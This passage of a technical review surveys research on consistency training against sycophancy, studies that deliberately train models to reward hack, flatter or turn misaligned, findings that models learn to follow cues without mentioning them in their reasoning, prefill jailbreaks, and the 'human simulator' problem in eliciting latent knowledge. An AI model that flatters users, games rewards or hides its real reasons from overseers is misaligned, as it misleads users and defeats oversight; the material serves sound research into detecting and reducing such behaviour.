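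For language models, Detkov and Thomson took family and succession relations from Wikidata, a public database, and renamed the people so that the models could not rely on facts they already knew. They trained models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters on sentences that either included or omitted the person in the middle:

- "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera."
- "Dana's parent's parent is Vera."

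Both training sets also contained single facts, because a language model trained on the second sentence alone would never have to produce the name Ines. The test covered facts the models had not seen, such as who Dana's grandparent was.

The models averaged about 1% accuracy on predecessors and grandparents when the middle person was included. Leaving that person out raised accuracy to 45% for working out a predecessor from a successor or the reverse, and to 73% for grandparents. The grandparent score warrants the same caution as before, because "Dana's parent's parent is Vera" already states the missing fact in other words. Detkov and Thomson removed such shortcuts only in the artificial world, so it is unclear how far the language models' score would fall without them.

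Neither kind of sentence taught the models to work out children from parents. A parent can have several children, so "parent" has no single opposite the way a step to the right does. In an artificial family tree where every parent had one child, compositional training reached 99% accuracy. Giving each parent a 10% chance of a second child cut accuracy to 63%, and a 50% chance cut it to 13%. Parents in the Wikidata set had 2.5 children on average, which probably explains why the models failed on it.

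## Training language models to ignore irrelevant cues

Some parts of an input should not affect any step of the computation. Suppose a user asks a language model what 2 + 2 is, gives the options (A) 5 and (B) 4, and adds that they like answer A. The remark does not change the correct answer, but language models often adjust their answers to fit such remarks, a tendency called *sycophancy*.

Irrelevant cues, such as a user's stated opinion, make pairs easy to produce. A *clean prompt* contains only the request, and a *wrapped prompt* contains the same request plus a cue that should not change the response. Both prompts need the same answer, so the sub-computation they share is the whole task. The shortcut is to follow the cue, which gives the right answer whenever the user is right.

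### Training on the clean response

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua, Rees and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a model to respond to the wrapped prompt as it already responds to the clean one. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, gave the model each clean prompt before training and saved its response. They then trained the model for one pass through the data to produce the saved response y when it received the wrapped prompt:

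loss = −Σ ln P(yₜ | wrapped prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the t-th token (a word or part of a word) of the response. If the model answered "B" to the clean prompt but gives "B" a probability of only 0.4 when the user likes A, that token adds 0.92 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9, it would add 0.11.

Unlike the field-goal loss, BCT has a fixed target, so the model can't lower the loss by giving every prompt the same empty reply. However, if the clean answer is wrong, BCT trains the model to repeat the mistake when the cue is present. Like any consistency loss, it also fails to penalise habits that do not depend on the cue, such as predicting what a human judge would say instead of answering truthfully.

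Developers could instead train on a fixed collection of good answers, but Irpan and colleagues point out that such collections go out of date. The developer's guidelines may change, or the answers may come from an older and weaker model. When they trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. With BCT, its accuracy was 89.1%.

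### Matching activations

Irpan and colleagues also introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which compares the model's internal state on the two prompts instead of its responses. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token, and every layer adds to it. ACT trains the model to have nearly the same residual stream with the cue as without it.

To check whether matching activations would help, they first ran Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on wrapped prompts and replaced its activations at every layer and every prompt token with those from the clean prompt. The patched model avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% for the unpatched model. Replacing the activations at a single middle layer gave only 65%.

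The patch removed nearly all of the cue's effect. Gemma 2 2B gets 61% of MMLU questions right without a cue. If its mistakes were spread evenly across the three wrong options, about 13% of its answers would match the user's suggestion by chance, which is close to the 14% that still matched after the patch.

Nobody can patch a model this way in normal use, because it requires a clean version of each prompt. ACT therefore trains the model to produce similar activations by itself:

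loss = average over layers and tokens of ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²

Here h is the residual stream of the model being trained, and h₀ is that of the original model. The original model is frozen, so only the activations on the wrapped prompt can change.

In early experiments, comparing every token position made the model's behaviour diverge. Irpan and colleagues therefore compare only the longest run of identical tokens at the end of the two prompts. If the user's remark comes before the question, this run includes the whole question. If the remark comes last, the run may be only the marker that ends the prompt, in which case the loss constrains very little.

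### Results on Gemma and Gemini

The training pairs came from question sets other than MMLU, and in each wrapped prompt the user preferred a wrong answer. The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong answer on MMLU and how accurate it was without cues.

| Model | Avoids cue, original | Avoids cue, BCT | Avoids cue, ACT | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, BCT | Accuracy, ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
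| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

On the Gemma models, BCT and ACT both improved resistance to the cue by 10 to 15 points. On Gemini, which was already more resistant, BCT added 3.2 points, while ACT added 0.7 and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. Each figure has a margin of error of about one point, so ACT's gain on Gemini may be noise.

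ACT also performed much worse than the patch it imitates, reaching 64% on Gemma 2 2B compared with 86% for patching. Two likely reasons are that ACT covers only the matching final tokens and that training does not bring the loss to zero.

BCT and ACT achieve similar scores but change the model in different ways. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B with BCT, the distance between its activations on clean and wrapped prompts grew. A model can thus learn to give the same answer to both prompts while its internal states move further apart. Training with ACT barely reduced the BCT loss.

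Both methods also made models less likely to comply with disguised harmful requests. BCT had the larger effect but made models refuse more harmless ones.

### Starting from a model that already misbehaves

Using the clean response as a target makes sense only if that response is good. For the harmful requests, Irpan and colleagues kept only prompts that the model refused in their clean form. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied models whose behaviour was bad from the start. They took seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and trained them to show one of four failures, which gave 108 deliberately misaligned models:

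- **Reward hacking:** earning a high score without doing the task, for example by writing a program that contains the expected test results.
- **Emergent misalignment:** harmful behaviour on many subjects after training on one kind of bad advice, here risky financial advice.
- **Spurious correlations:** rating restaurant reviews as positive because they mention "ambiance", which predicted the rating in training but not in the test.
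- **Sycophancy:** agreeing with a user's wrong answer. The training set had only about 20 examples, in which the user proposed the greatest common divisor of two numbers and was always right.

They then applied seven methods to these models. Two were BCT and ACT. In the other five, the model writes new answers and trains on a selection of them:

- Self-confidence samples three answers and keeps the one to which the model gives the highest average log-probability per token.
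- Diverse decoding produces three answers with different search procedures, and a separate ranking model chooses one.
- Multi-view consistency keeps an answer only if it agrees with one the model gives after step-by-step reasoning or in a structured format.
- Self-refinement asks the model to improve its own draft.
- Self-rewarding asks the model to score its answer from 0 to 5, and trains it on the score and the answer together.

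As a control, models were trained on a single answer per prompt, with no scoring or selection. The paper reports 602 runs in total, but its counts for the four failures add up to 682, apparently because BCT and ACT had 80 runs each, not 80 between them. For each failure, the table shows how often its rate fell across all seven methods, then the average change in that rate in percentage points. The averages exclude the 70-billion-parameter models.

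| Failure | Runs with a reduction | Five answer-writing methods | BCT | ACT | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −9.1 | −48.5 | −55.2 | −7.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −1.8 | −17.5 | −17.2 | −0.8 |
| Spurious correlations | 50% | −0.3 | −13.2 | +9.5 | +1.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +4.2 | +10.0 | +18.8 | −0.7 |

Reward hacking and emergent misalignment usually fell, sycophancy usually rose, and there was no systematic effect on spurious correlations. ACT increased sycophancy in 18 of 20 runs. BCT increased it in 13 of 20, which could be chance.

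The result for spurious correlations fits the earlier argument that training on a pair of inputs can remove a shortcut only if the pair exposes it. The answer-writing methods compare or revise answers to the same review, so they never test the effect of removing the word "ambiance".

### Why sycophancy rose

Irpan and colleagues found that BCT and ACT reduce sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute their different result to the starting models. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary models, whose clean responses were usually not sycophantic, so training taught them to respond the same way to the wrapped prompts. Africa and Mani started with models that were already sycophantic, and whose clean responses often contained the sycophancy that training was supposed to remove.

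This explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. In the paper's example, the clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 without suggesting an answer, so even a sycophantic model has nothing to agree with. The two studies also produced their targets differently. Irpan and colleagues took them from the original model, whereas Africa and Mani's appendix describes running the clean prompt through the model again at every training step, which would let the target drift as the model changed.

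The control, training on the model's own unselected answers, reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points, close to the 9.1-point average for the five answer-writing methods. Much of their benefit may therefore come from retraining on self-written text. But the control did not increase sycophancy, which suggests that choosing or refining answers caused the increase seen with the answer-writing methods.

Selecting the highest-scoring answer can make a model more sycophantic if high-scoring answers are more often sycophantic. Suppose half of a model's answers score high and 60% of those are sycophantic, compared with 20% of the low-scoring half. A single random answer is sycophantic 40% of the time. If the model samples three answers and keeps one with the highest score, the chance of at least one high score is 7/8, so the rate rises to 7/8 × 60% + 1/8 × 20% = 55%. Africa and Mani prove the general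 rule that selection increases misbehaviour when higher scores go with more of it and reduces it when they go with less.

In the experiments, however, the score usually had little connection to the rate of misbehaviour. For reward hacking, choosing among several sampled answers often gave a worse result than generating just one. The statistical evidence that selection causes sycophancy is also weak. In direct comparisons, only multi-view consistency increased sycophancy significantly more than the control did. Most of the methods also differed from the control in sampling answers randomly, whereas the control always took the most probable next token.

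The control also doesn't explain BCT's effect on reward hacking, which was 34 points larger in matched runs. Some of that effect may come from damage to the models' capabilities. In one appendix table, average MMLU accuracy is 25.7% after BCT and 28.2% after ACT, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while the other five methods average about 52%. Other appendix tables are hard to reconcile with these figures, but if the figures are right, some models may have stopped reward hacking because they could no longer do the tasks.

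Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens failures that take a stable form and weakens those that vary. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement, while reward hacking took many forms. As evidence, they report that answers from an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model diverged about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This compares two models, so it is only indirect evidence about how stable a single model's behaviour is.

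The results also varied by model. On Llama 3.1 8B, the answer-writing methods increased sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base version but left it almost unchanged in the instruction-tuned version. On models with 70 billion parameters, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by 23 points on average. Africa and Mani recommend reducing sycophancy before consistency training and testing for misbehaviour again afterwards.

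### Matching attention or MLP states

Each transformer layer has two main parts. Attention heads determine how much information each token takes from the tokens before it, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) developed a consistency loss for each part.

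MLP consistency training (MLPCT) compares the activations inside the MLPs using cosine distance, which depends on their direction but not their size. Training changes only the attention weights, so it can alter these activations only by changing the MLPs' inputs.

Attention consistency training (AttCT) compares how each head distributes its attention over the tokens that the two prompts share. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures each distribution against their average m:

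JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

For the distributions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) from the first section, this gives 0.063. The value can never exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, even if one head gives no attention to a token that the other relies on, in which case KL divergence would be infinite.

Averaged over five models, AttCT and MLPCT both reduced sycophancy more than BCT. On the main measure for new cues, where lower is better, AttCT scored 0.019 and MLPCT 0.19. ACT did best on a separate MMLU test. These rankings depend on the set-up, since a later comparison on shared data found AttCT weaker than BCT on one of two models.

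Gautam and colleagues also tried other kinds of cues, including prefill attacks, in which someone writes the opening words of the model's reply, such as an agreement to help with a harmful request. Internal matching fails on these attacks because a token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones. The activations before the inserted words are therefore the same in both versions, so a loss that compares them starts at zero and doesn't change the model. BCT compares responses instead, and it reduced the success rate of these attacks to zero.

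In another test, a model's answers were rejected up to 20 times in a row, which can make Gemma models write as if they were distressed. BCT almost eliminated this, while ACT, MLPCT and AttCT made it worse. But Gautam and colleagues note in a summary of the work that BCT on these conversations also made the model worse at refusing dangerous requests, where staying calm and continuing to help is no longer a good response.

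MLPCT sometimes removed useful behaviour along with the unwanted behaviour. A model given a series of harmless facts about a historical figure may start to answer as that person, which is a problem for figures such as Hitler. BCT and MLPCT both stopped this, but after MLPCT the model also struggled to discuss biographical facts about harmless people.

The three internal methods seem to make similar changes. Training with any one of them also lowered the losses of the other two, and all three shifted the residual stream in similar directions. BCT mainly lowered its own loss and moved the residual stream in a different direction.

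### Following a cue without mentioning it

People can check a language model's written reasoning for problems, such as a statement that it chose B because the user suggested B. BCT discourages such statements because its target is a response to a prompt that contained no suggestion. Any mention of the cue departs from that target, even in a response that rejects the cue. A model could therefore learn to stop mentioning the cue while still following it, which researchers call obfuscation.

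Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found evidence of this in Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B. They used BCT to train the models to resist one kind of cue, an argument for a wrong answer, and tested them on that cue and five others. On questions where adding the cue had switched the answer to the wrong option it pointed to, both models mentioned the cue much less often after BCT, including when the type of cue was new to them. Control models trained on clean responses to clean prompts still mentioned it about as often as before.

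Imran and colleagues sampled one response with the cue and one without, so some switches were chance variation unrelated to the cue. If BCT removed real cases of cue-following, chance switches would make up a larger share of those that remained, and mentions would fall without any obfuscation. This weakness in the measure is less likely to explain the result for GPT-OSS on new cues, where BCT did not significantly reduce the average switch rate but mentions still fell.

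Their proposed remedy, rate-matching consistency training (RMCT), compares how often the model chooses the cued answer and ignores the rest of the response. For each question, the model writes 128 responses to the clean prompt and 128 to the wrapped one. Each response to the wrapped prompt receives

reward = −(p − p_ref) × (T − p)

where p is the share of wrapped responses that give the cued answer, p_ref is the share of clean responses that do, and T is 1 if this response gives the cued answer and 0 if it does not. Suppose the shares are 40% and 5%. A response that gives the cued answer gets −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other response gets +0.14. Once the two shares are equal, every reward is zero.

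As in *CC-LEARN*, the reward depends on answers and not on the wording of the reasoning, so a model can mention the cue without penalty. Mentions did not fall significantly on any new type of cue. GPT-OSS mentioned new cues more often on average, but mentioned the cue used in training less often. If responses that mention a cue usually also follow it, a reward against following it can still discourage mentions.

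RMCT reduced cue-following less than BCT did on the training cue. On new cues, the two methods did equally well with Llama, and RMCT did better with GPT-OSS. BCT made GPT-OSS more likely to defend a wrong answer that the researchers had placed earlier in the conversation. RMCT needed 64 training questions, while BCT needed at least 2,000, but RMCT had to generate 16,384 responses to its 64 questions.

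These experiments used two fairly small models and very hard questions, and accuracy was never much above 20%. The definition of a mention was also generous, since it included any text that would make no sense without the cue. A person who didn't know what to look for might notice fewer of these mentions, both before and after training.

### What remains inside the model

A disposition can also survive inside the model. Prakhar Gupta and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT on the same data. They used a small set of attention heads that earlier work had linked to cue-following. Some of these heads attend to the letter the cue suggests, and others carry its effect to the answer.

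After training, for questions the cue still made the model get wrong, they replaced these heads' activations with those from the clean prompt. This corrected 60% to 91% of the errors, depending on the method and model. Replacing random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. These heads had also accounted for most such errors before training, so none of the methods had removed this route from cue to answer.

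The test covers only cases where training had failed, so it does not show what the heads do when the model resists the cue. In a second test, for ACT and AttCT, Gupta and colleagues copied attention weights from the trained model into the original, one block of layers at a time. Copying either of the two blocks before the cue-carrying heads reproduced about half to three quarters of the improvement, while copying the layers after those heads reproduced at most 8%. ACT and AttCT therefore seem to work mainly by changing what reaches these heads.

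If the heads still work, the model might still follow a cue in an unfamiliar place, and it often did. Every training cue came before the question. When the test cue did too, each method removed at least 80% of the cue-following that led to wrong answers. When the test cue came after the answer options, ACT and AttCT removed only 14% to 28%. RMCT's effect on Llama depended much less on the cue's position. Putting BCT's training cues in several positions instead made it work on cues at the end of the prompt too, but on Llama this halved its effect on cues at the start.

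The models did not learn to tell good cues from bad ones, even with better targets. Each of the four losses is lowest when the model ignores the cue, and four fifths of the training cues were wrong. Gupta and colleagues tried a version of BCT with the correct answers as targets, so the target agreed with the cue whenever the cue was right. On Gemma, this still reduced the influence of correct cues slightly more than that of wrong ones, and it weakened the protection against wrong cues.

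They also trained models on their own clean responses without any cues, much like Africa and Mani's control. On Gemma, this reduced following of the training cue two thirds as much as BCT did, so much of BCT's benefit there did not come from comparing clean and wrapped prompts. On Llama, it increased cue-following.

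## Honest answers versus predictions of human judgement

A developer can delete a user's opinion from a prompt and see whether the answer changes. The opinions of the people who label the training data are harder to remove, because the labels record those opinions. A model trained on human answers may learn to report what it knows, or it may learn to predict what a person would say. If people are right about every training example, both approaches give the same answers on those examples, so a developer cannot tell from the labels which one the model has learned.

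### Two ways to answer

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the problem using the example of an AI that guards a diamond. Its predictor forecasts what a camera will show after a series of actions. Its reporter uses the predictor's internal information to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People label only the cases they can follow.

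The reporter could be a *direct translator*, which puts the predictor's information into human terms, or a *human simulator*, which works out what a person watching the video would conclude. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and makes the camera keep showing it. Asked whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator answers "no" if the predictor has represented the theft, while the human simulator answers "yes". Simulating a person is therefore a shortcut that works except when the person would be fooled.

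Training may favour the shortcut of predicting human judgement for two reasons. If some labels are wrong in a predictable way, a system that copies the mistakes has a lower loss than one that answers honestly. Predicting human judgement may also be simpler. A predictor that forecasts a world with people in it already has a model of how they talk, so predicting their answer only requires finding that model, while answering honestly requires rules for turning the predictor's information into language.

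### Making honesty pay for itself

Earlier in 2021, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group, proposed a way to offset the second advantage. The network has two output parts, called heads, that share one model of the world. One head answers honestly, and the other predicts a person's answer. The heads must agree on a set of questions that people can answer correctly. This is output-level consistency, but it compares two answers to one question instead of the answers to two inputs.

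Agreement alone would not favour honesty, because both ways of answering already give the same results on these questions. The benefit depends on choosing the network's parameters in two stages:

1. Choose both heads and part of the world model, leaving out the facts about how people answer questions.
2. Fill in the rest of the world model, including the people, and keep only versions in which the heads agree.

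Christiano assumes that training favours networks with short descriptions, so that each extra bit halves a network's probability. In his example, the world model takes a trillion bits, the honest head 10,000 and the predicting head 1,000.

| Method | What the network contains | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Predicting head | N + 1,000 |
| Ordinary training | Honest head | N + 10,000 |
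| Two stages | Both heads | N + 11,000 − 10,000 = N + 1,000 |

The 10,000 bits in the last row come from the second stage. Most ways of filling in the people would make them use language wrongly, and the heads would then disagree. If only one way in 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ produces agreement, requiring agreement supplies 10,000 bits of the human model that the network would otherwise have to specify. This saving offsets the bits needed to specify the honest head, because the head's rules for using language also constrain how the people in the world model can behave.

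For a neural network, Christiano expressed the idea as a score for two sets of parameters. Training starts from θ₀, the first stage gives θ₁ and the second gives θ₂:

score = L(θ₂) − ‖θ₁ − θ₀‖² − ‖θ₂ − θ₁‖² − λC(θ₂) − ln Z(θ₁)

L is the log-probability of the labels under the first head, and the squared distances penalise complexity. C is the average disagreement between the heads, so λC is an ordinary consistency loss. The last term contains

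Z(θ₁) = ∫ exp(−‖θ − θ₁‖² − λC(θ)) dθ

which is small when few ways of completing the network make the heads agree. A small Z raises the score, and this term provides the saving in the table.

Even if all this works, the honest network only ties with one that predicts human judgement, at N + 1,000 bits. To break the tie, Christiano added a second, more careful labelling process that uses extra cameras and AI assistants to catch some of the first process's mistakes. The heads still have to agree only where the simple labels are right, but the first head must also fit the careful labels. This rules out a head that predicts the simple labels. A head that predicts the careful labels would fit, but if it takes 2,000 bits, the total is N + 2,000, more than the honest network needs.

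The figures are illustrative, and the advantage holds only if the labels contain no mistakes that the model can predict. With enough data, even rare predictable mistakes would favour the simulator. Christiano suggested training only on comparisons where people are confident that one answer is better.

### Cheaper ways to satisfy the condition

Evan Hubinger worked on the proposal with Christiano and described its problems in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021). The method is a theoretical contest in which a defender proposes a rule that should make the honest model at least as probable as the dishonest one, and an attacker looks for a dishonest model that is simpler under that rule.

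One problem is the division into two stages. Christiano's calculation assumes that the network can leave a human-sized gap in its world model without much disadvantage. If training favours a different division, such as spreading the computation evenly over all the parameters, the argument fails. Hubinger suggests using networks that can grow, with a penalty proportional to their size.

A more serious problem is that a dishonest network could use the check to impose a different condition, such as requiring the world model to predict one half of every training input from the other half. Few world models can do that, so the condition would specify much of the network's world model in very few bits, without requiring honest answers. An honest network could impose the same condition as well as agreement. But a world model that predicts the data this well probably already contains most of what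 there is to know about language, so adding agreement would save fewer bits than the honest head takes to specify.

Hubinger considers this probably the most damaging attack on the original version. The proposed repair requires the heads to agree on all possible inputs, so that the condition contains no information about the training data. But people can't answer every possible question, so the heads should have to agree only when the person in the world model ought to understand the question.

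That exception creates a loophole, which Hubinger calls "rocks for brains". If the person in the world model understands nothing, the heads never have to agree. The saving depended on the condition being hard to meet, but a very simple human model now meets it. The condition is open to the first attack if it is checked on the training data, and to this one if it is checked on all inputs. A possible fix is to require agreement only on basic facts about the world, if they can be defined simply without referring to a person.

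The network could also make agreement easier by simplifying its model of the world. Hubinger's example is a human model in which nobody chooses to live for a million years. This fits the training data, and the network no longer has to work out what such a person would do or say. Christiano had suggested holding the honest head fixed while training the heads to agree, which should remove the incentive to simplify. Hubinger's formal version of this proposal gives the honest model a factor-of-two advantage over the trick, which may not be enough.

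The proposal also addresses only one route to the shortcut. Christiano and colleagues point out that a reporter that cannot easily reuse the predictor's knowledge of people could learn to simulate them by itself, and that this might still be simpler than translating. A description of human reasoning is the same length whatever the size of the predictor, but a translation may get longer as the predictor becomes more detailed, for example if the predictor represents a room as atoms and the question is how many people are in it.

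### Comparing answers across situations

A human simulator processes each video separately, so its answers about different videos may be inconsistent. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, some action plans repeatedly access a certain location in the computer's memory, which helps to corrupt the camera. People can see that a plan accesses this location, but they do not know what effect this has.

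Among these plans, tampering makes the diamond look safe 49% of the time and the AI really stops the thief 1% of the time, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. A person would expect it to look safe only 2% of the time, and would think tampering and a successful defence equally likely.

| Reporter | Reports tampering | Reports a safe diamond | Reports both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% |
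| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | under 1% |

The direct translator's two answers are independent, since 49% of 1% is about 0.5%. The simulator's answers are negatively correlated, occurring together less often than the roughly 6% expected if they were independent. This is because whenever the diamond looks safe, the simulated person needs one explanation and seldom two. A designer could penalise this correlation without knowing what happened in any of the videos.

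Changing the input gradually provides another check. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) describes a winning proposal by Sam Marks in which a thief puts up a screen showing a picture of the room with the diamond in it. The screen takes one second to go up in the first attempt, half a second in the next, then a quarter, until it goes up between two frames and nobody can see it happen. The direct translator's answers barely change from one attempt to the next, while the human simulator's answer switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe". The designer could therefore pair inputs that give the predictor nearly the same internal state and penalise large differences between the answers.

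This fails if small changes in the predictor's state can represent large changes in the world. For example, the predictor might store facts in something like sentences, where adding the word "not" reverses the meaning. An honest reporter would then have to change its answers abruptly too.

### A simulated person can be consistent

The general counterexample is a reporter that predicts which set of answers will look consistent to people, instead of predicting what they would say about one video. In the diamond example, it could start with the human simulator's answers and adjust them to remove correlations that people would find suspicious, while still matching the videos.

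To do this, the reporter has to identify where people's expectations are wrong, for example that the diamond looks safe more often than they would expect. Running the whole predictor many times to find out would take a lot of computation, but a rougher model might be good enough. Christiano and colleagues suppose that the human model has size N, the rough model 2N and the predictor 10¹² × N. Running the rough model many times could then take less computation than direct translation.

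They suspect that some dishonest strategy can pass any set of checks, because otherwise consistency would be enough to determine the truth. Consistency regularisation has the same limit, since it does not penalise a shortcut that agrees across a pair. But they describe their argument as far from conclusive. A reporter has no information about which other inputs people will compare with the current one, and the number of combinations grows exponentially, so answering honestly might be the easiest way to stay consistent across all of them.

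Christiano and colleagues also suggest using consistency to shorten the description of an honest reporter. If the predictor represents the world as quarks, for instance, the designer need not specify which arrangements count as diamond. It may be enough to say that diamond is rare, hard and sparkly, then search for a function that fits. But it is hard to describe a set of candidate functions that excludes the human simulator, which would also fit what people know about diamonds.

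Several prize proposals used consistency more narrowly, to make it harder for the reporter to communicate in code. They rewarded the reporter when its answers helped a second AI with some task, on the theory that honest answers are the most informative. The reporter could cheat by encoding information in its answers to questions that people can't answer. Requiring the answers to be consistent with each other makes this harder, but leaves some answers unconstrained. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of events on the dark side of the moon, which have no connection to the other questions. In some cases, the answer to whether anyone has tampered with the camera is also unconstrained.

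### A statement and its negation

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, looks for a model's knowledge in its activations instead of its answers. It trains a probe without labels on pairs of contradictory texts and leaves the language model unchanged. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025), which extends the method, gives the example pair "Cats are mammals. Yes." and "Cats are mammals. No."

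The two texts always differ in their last word, so a probe could separate them by detecting "Yes" and "No". To prevent this, CCS subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. The probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". The loss for the pair is

loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term requires the probabilities to sum to one. The second requires one of them to be close to zero, because otherwise the probe could output 0.5 every time.

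| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The final score for the statement is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85 in the first row and 0.15 in the last. Those rows have the same loss but opposite meanings, so someone still has to decide which end of the scale means "true".

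Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that the CCS loss also does not favour truth over any other feature that is 1 for some statements and 0 for the rest, such as whether a character in the prompt agrees with the statement. For any such feature h, a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has zero loss, because its probabilities sum to one and the smaller is always zero. In their experiments, CCS often found a character's opinion or the presence of irrelevant extra words instead of the truth. They concluded that CCS finds whichever feature is most prominent in the activations.

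A model that predicts what a person believes can satisfy the CCS loss as well as one that answers honestly. Someone who thinks the diamond is in the vault will reject the statement that it is not, so predictions of their answers to the two statements will also be consistent.

### Later tests of truth probes

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS and several other methods on data designed to be more like real use. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B judged correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. The researchers picked one of the two solutions to each problem at random and gave it an irrelevant feature: a character's approval, extra punctuation or a different tense. Accuracy fell most for the features that stood out most to the model.

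They also used political statements, with a prompt asking either whether a statement was factually correct or which political side it was on. Most methods found the political side in both cases, so they did well on the political question and badly on the factual one. The same thing happened with online comments, where toxicity stood out more than other kinds of incivility.

Two further tests changed the mix of examples. In one, the training set contained mostly or only safe computer commands, as it might in practice, and the method had to recognise malicious ones. The other mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer, to test whether the methods were less confident about the opinions. No method performed reliably well on any of the three challenges. Combining several probes, or adding labelled examples from an easier task, helped only partly.

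Canavan and colleagues used labels to choose which end of the CCS scale meant "true", and chose the layer where CCS worked best on the unmodified mathematics problems. CCS's failures are therefore unlikely to come from choosing the wrong end of the scale or a poor layer.

Labels do not necessarily solve the problem. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes trained with labels on contexts in which the model answers truthfully. The correct answer and the model's output are the same there, so a probe may learn to detect either one. In a game that includes deceptive contexts, such probes recovered the true answer from the model's middle layers but gave the opposite answer in later layers. A below-chance result may therefore mean that the probe is tracking the output, not that the model no longer represents the true answer. Where labelled deceptive examples exist, the paper recommends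 training on both kinds of context, because the correct answer and the output differ only in the deceptive ones.

### The 2026 impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formalise the problem with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose arrows show how variables affect one another, with separate nodes for an AI's decisions and its reward. In one example, an AI answers questions about weather reports that list temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects these measurements, but the reports do not record it, so the developers cannot make the reward depend on it directly.

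An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the value that the AI's own model of the world considers most probable. During training, the AI earns a reward when its answer matches an evaluator's best guess. An AI that always gives this guess is an *evaluation simulator*, a more general version of the human simulator. Friedl and colleagues prove two results:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that earns the highest possible reward is an evaluation simulator.
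- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other conditions, a training method that is *indifferent* between optimal AIs may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest AI.

The proof of the second result compares the goal of telling the truth with the goal of matching the evaluator. Both goals lead to the same answers throughout training, so an AI with either one is optimal there. Outside training, the answers differ wherever the evaluator is wrong. For example, an engineer may label simple programs correctly but miss a subtle bug in a harder one. An AI that learned to predict the engineer's labels would then call the faulty program correct.

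Indifference means that, for all the developers know, the method could produce either AI. The theorem's result depends largely on this assumption, because if a method may produce any optimal AI, and the evaluation simulator is one of them, then the method may produce the simulator. The theorem does not give a probability for that outcome.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and the developers describe the world with the same variables. This leaves out a predictor that represents the world in terms of atoms, a case central to the work of Christiano and colleagues. The first result also requires, among other things, that the AI's answers affect nothing except its reward.

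The paper does not discuss consistency conditions, but its definition of indifference implies that adding one leaves the method indifferent between an honest AI and an evaluation simulator if both satisfy it. The theorem then still applies. This holds for any condition that compares answers within the training conditions, where the two AIs answer identically. It also holds for the requirement that answers about a statement and its negation be consistent, provided that the evaluator's own judgements obey that rule.

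A comparison that includes cases where the evaluator would be wrong can reject a plain human simulator, as the correlation test for the diamond can. A method that always rejected the simulator would not be indifferent between it and an honest AI, so the theorem would not apply. The method might still produce a reporter that had learned to look consistent.

Christiano's agreement condition was meant to make the honest model more likely without ruling out the simulator. The theorem would still apply, but "may produce" is true whether the chance is one in a million or one in two, so the result is little evidence against the proposal.

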